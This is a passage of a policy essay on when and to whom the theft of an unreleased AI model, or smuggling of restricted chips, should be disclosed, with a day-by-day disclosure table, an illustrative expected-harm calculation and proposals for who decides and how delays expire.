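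Bank associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish the rule, arguing among other things that public reports conflict with confidential ones, according to LexBlog. Five associations asked again in April 2026, freewritings.law reports. The rule still appeared to be in force in early December, but the SEC is reviewing its disclosure requirements. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a proposal to give newly listed companies at least five years of lighter duties. The examples it gives concern audits and executive pay, not incident reports.

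The theft of an unreleased flagship model would probably be material, so Anthropic, once it is listed, and any developer that lists after it would have to disclose such a theft publicly. California's law would not require any developer to report the theft to anybody if no one had been hurt, so an unlisted rival could say nothing about it.

### Warning a victim and naming a culprit

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The duty applies only when an agency has credible and specific information, and the agency should resolve doubts in favour of a warning. A senior official can waive the duty for listed reasons, such as undue danger to a source, but the agency must record why. The directive sets no fixed deadline, because the time available depends on the threat.

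The directive does not cover the theft of a model, however valuable. It could apply later, if an informant reported that the thief planned to use the copy in an attack likely to kill hospital patients. Executive Order 13636, issued in 2013, comes closer to covering theft. It directs agencies to write unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific American targets and pass them on quickly, while protecting sources. But it gives no rule for cases where a useful warning would expose the source.

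*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), by the political scientists Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, proposes a framework for deciding whether to name a culprit. It groups the considerations under intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical setting and what the government will do after the announcement. Officials must consider how sure they are, what an accusation would reveal, whether allies will support it and whether sanctions will follow. Egloff and Smeets argue that more attribution is not always better, and that governments should decide case by case in pursuit of a consistent goal. Their framework does not include a deadline or a reviewing body, but a government could add both.

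### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish after the maker has had time to produce a fix. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to dangerous abilities in AI models, such as finding ways to attack computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer or outside researcher who discovers such an ability would report it to a coordinator in government. Before the public heard about it, the coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

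The criterion is how seriously the ability threatens security or public safety. Congress would choose the coordinator, and the President or Congress would name an agency to lead the defenders in each field. O'Brien and colleagues aim to give defenders as much time as possible, which makes sense for an ability that only the developer knows about. After a theft, the thief already has the model, so that aim could become an excuse for waiting. Their proposal also relied partly on a reporting duty in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their list of defenders is still helpful, especially the computing providers, who could tighten security and check records of who is renting chips.

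Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if the maker has done nothing. In 2025 it also began announcing which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, within about a week of privately reporting the flaw to the maker. The announcement gives users early notice without teaching attackers how to exploit the flaw.

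### A stolen model, day by day

In the earlier example, a foreign laboratory copied an unreleased model through a maintenance contractor's login. The developer found the copying in its own logs, and an intelligence service has an informant in the laboratory, where about a dozen people know about the copy. The contractor also works for other data centres. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer isn't listed on a stock exchange.

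Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie incident reporting to the public purposes it serves. The same principle helps in a single case. The people deciding should share a fact with someone only if they can say what that person will do with it. The table applies this rule to the six parts of the account. Each column shows who should know by that day, beyond those already told.

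| Part of the account | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 90 | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | The developer's leaders and the FBI | The public | No one new | No one new |
| What was taken | The FBI and the intelligence service | Cloud companies and the intelligence committees | The public, if the model is on sale | The public in any case |
| How | The contractor and the FBI | The contractor's other clients and rival developers | The public | Researchers, in technical detail |
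| By whom | The few officials who handle the case | The intelligence committees | Officials who would impose sanctions, and close allies | The public, if open evidence is enough or the informant is safe |
| On what evidence | The FBI gets the logs; the informant's report stays in the service | The committees read the report without the informant's name | The public gets a summary of the logs | Researchers get the logs; the informant's report stays secret |
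| With what damage | The FBI gets a first guess | The committees get a range | The public learns of dangers to others | The public gets a full assessment |

The dates are outer limits, and shorter legal deadlines, such as the five days in the European code, override them. Cloud companies in particular should hear about the incident within days.

The public notice can wait until the contractor has replaced its logins. Replacing them should take less than two weeks and will probably alert the laboratory anyway. The developer should say that its own staff found the copying in the company's records, which is true and gives the laboratory an explanation that doesn't involve an informant. The developer should not describe what the model can do in the notice.

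The contractor's other clients need to know how the thief got in before the public does, so that they can check their own records. The developer could tell rival laboratories through an industry channel. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, sought comments in August 2026 on guidelines for exchanging information about AI security incidents, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Newsletter September 2026* (2026). After 90 days the public can learn the general method too, since a client nobody contacted may still be exposed.

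The government shares the laboratory's name most slowly, because the developer, the contractor and the other clients can do what they need to without it. The committees need the name to judge whether the intelligence service is acting sensibly on what it knows. Allies and sanctions officials need it when they start planning a response. If the logs, payment records or a test of the laboratory's public service later implicate the laboratory too, the government can name it on that evidence. But only a dozen people knew about the copy, so officials should withhold any detail that came from the informant until he and his family are safe.

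Damage is the part of an incident that people are most likely to get wrong early, because on the first day the developer knows how large the stolen files were but not what the thief will do with them. A damage estimate released that week would probably stay in the headlines after everyone involved had abandoned it. The developer should not wait, however, to warn particular people who are in danger. If the model is good at breaking into one kind of hospital equipment, the developer should tell the hospitals and the manufacturer as soon as it is sure of this, even if the public assessment is months away.

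If the developer were publicly listed, it might have to report to investors in the first or second week. It could file a short report that covers only the top row of the table and the likely effect on its business. It would need the Attorney General's help only if it wanted to wait longer, or if even a short report would endanger the informant.

### Publishing now or waiting

The calculation below shows what the decision on day 15 depends on. The developer can publish its notice now or wait another 90 days, during which the service hopes to get the informant out of the country. Private warnings have already gone to everyone on the contractor's list. The numbers are invented, and the harms are in arbitrary units.

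| Choice | What could go wrong | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | The notice leads the laboratory to the informant | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| Wait 90 days | A company that nobody warned loses a model the same way | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Wait 90 days | The theft leaks and the silence damages trust | 30% | 20 | 6 |

Publishing has an expected harm of 10 and waiting has an expected harm of 26, so the developer should publish. These figures leave out the developer's loss of customers because it would lose them sooner or later in either case.

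The answer depends mostly on the 2%. If *p* is the chance that the notice exposes the informant, publishing is better as long as

*p* × 500 < 26,

which means that *p* must be below 5.2%. The low figure is plausible here because the developer found the theft in its own logs. Now suppose that it had found nothing and learned of the theft only from the service. The laboratory would know that it had left no trace, and might wonder who had talked. If *p* were 20%, publishing would cost 100 and waiting would still cost 26. The Justice Department's guidelines treat this difference as important for the same reason.

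The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the informant will be safe after 90 days. If waiting only halved the danger to him, the threshold would rise from 5.2% to 10.4%, which would make publication easier to justify. The second is that the chance of another theft is 10% if warnings are given privately. If those warnings reached nearly everyone and the chance was only 2%, the calculation would favor neither choice.

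Waiting also harms people, so anyone deciding whether to publish has to weigh an informant's life against a company's losses, even if they object to putting the two on the same scale. They can raise the 500 as high as they like, which lowers the threshold. Even at *p* = 20%, four delays in a row would bring the expected harm to about 104 if each carried the same risks, slightly more than publishing at the start. In that case, silence makes sense only if the service can get the informant to safety within about a year.

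### If the loss were chips

Now suppose that the laboratory has no stolen model and the informant instead reports that a front company is buying restricted chips for it. The manufacturer's records show an ordinary sale and there are no logs of a break-in, so an early announcement would rely much more heavily on the informant. There is also no weakness for thousands of other organisations to fix. The warning needs to reach the manufacturer, its distributors and the data centres that might deal with the front company, and officials can contact most of them privately.

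On day 1, export investigators should know about the front company and start looking for customs and shipping records. They may want to let one shipment continue to follow it, but every shipment they let through strengthens the laboratory. By day 15, the manufacturer should know enough to stop selling. A private warning can name the buyer without revealing who is behind the purchases.

The largest change from the model theft case is when to name the culprit. The laboratory's name came last in that case because few people could use it, but sellers need the front company's name to know whom to refuse. By day 90 the government should add the company to its public list of restricted buyers, if the trade records alone support the listing. The informant's report and the laboratory's name can stay secret for longer. After two years officials could publish how many chips got through and by what route,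 since they can estimate this more firmly than the number of copies of a stolen model.

The securities rule on cybersecurity incidents would not apply, because nobody broke into the manufacturer's computers. Officials also need to weigh delay differently, since the main risk of waiting is now that the next shipment will get through. If they can seize it quietly, they have less reason to announce anything.

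### Who should decide

The developer should decide whether to disclose facts from its own records, which it knows best. But it should tell the FBI before it publishes, and let the government argue for a short delay. Otherwise it could endanger an informant it didn't know existed. It should also choose in advance which executive will decide, and who will take over if that person is responsible for the failure. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

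The intelligence service that runs an informant is poorly placed to decide whether to disclose what the informant reports, because it is harmed if its source is exposed but not if a warning never arrives. A department that promotes exports or is preparing a summit also has interests of its own. A small board like the one for software flaws would be fairer, if it could meet within two days. The intelligence service should explain the danger to its source and be able to appeal, but should not have a veto. At least one board member should speak for the companies and people who would benefit from a warning.

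CISA could fill that seat. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make it the lead agency for the AI sector. The designation might also bring more developers under a federal rule that requires reports to CISA within 72 hours. That rule had already missed its legal deadline of October 2025 (Hunton, *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*, 2026). CISA would be a poor choice to decide alone, because it would hear about the informant only from the service that wanted the incident kept secret.

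### Keeping a delay from becoming permanent

An official who asks for a delay should have to write down the event that will end it. "Until the contractor has replaced its logins" is a good answer, because others can check whether it has happened. "Until the matter is no longer sensitive" could justify silence for decades, as happened with the Venona telegrams. If nobody can name an event, the board should set a date.

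When the date arrives, publication should be automatic unless someone makes a new case against it. The securities rule works this way, whereas the process for software flaws keeps a flaw secret until the board votes to disclose it. For a stolen model, 30 days would be a reasonable first delay. A department head who had no part in the first decision should have to sign off on a second, and any delay beyond 120 days should go to the intelligence committees with the original documents. Each renewal should cover as few of the six parts as possible. For example, danger to the informant may justify withholding the laboratory's name for years, but it seldom justifies hiding how the thief got in.

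With an automatic deadline, an overworked official could miss a renewal and expose somebody. The deadline should therefore not apply to the informant's identity or anything that points to him. That information should stay secret until the service can show that he is safe, with a review every year. For everything else, the government could publish once a year how many delays it had granted, how many it had renewed and how long the oldest had lasted. If there were very few delays, it could combine several years' figures so that no laboratory could match them to its own theft.
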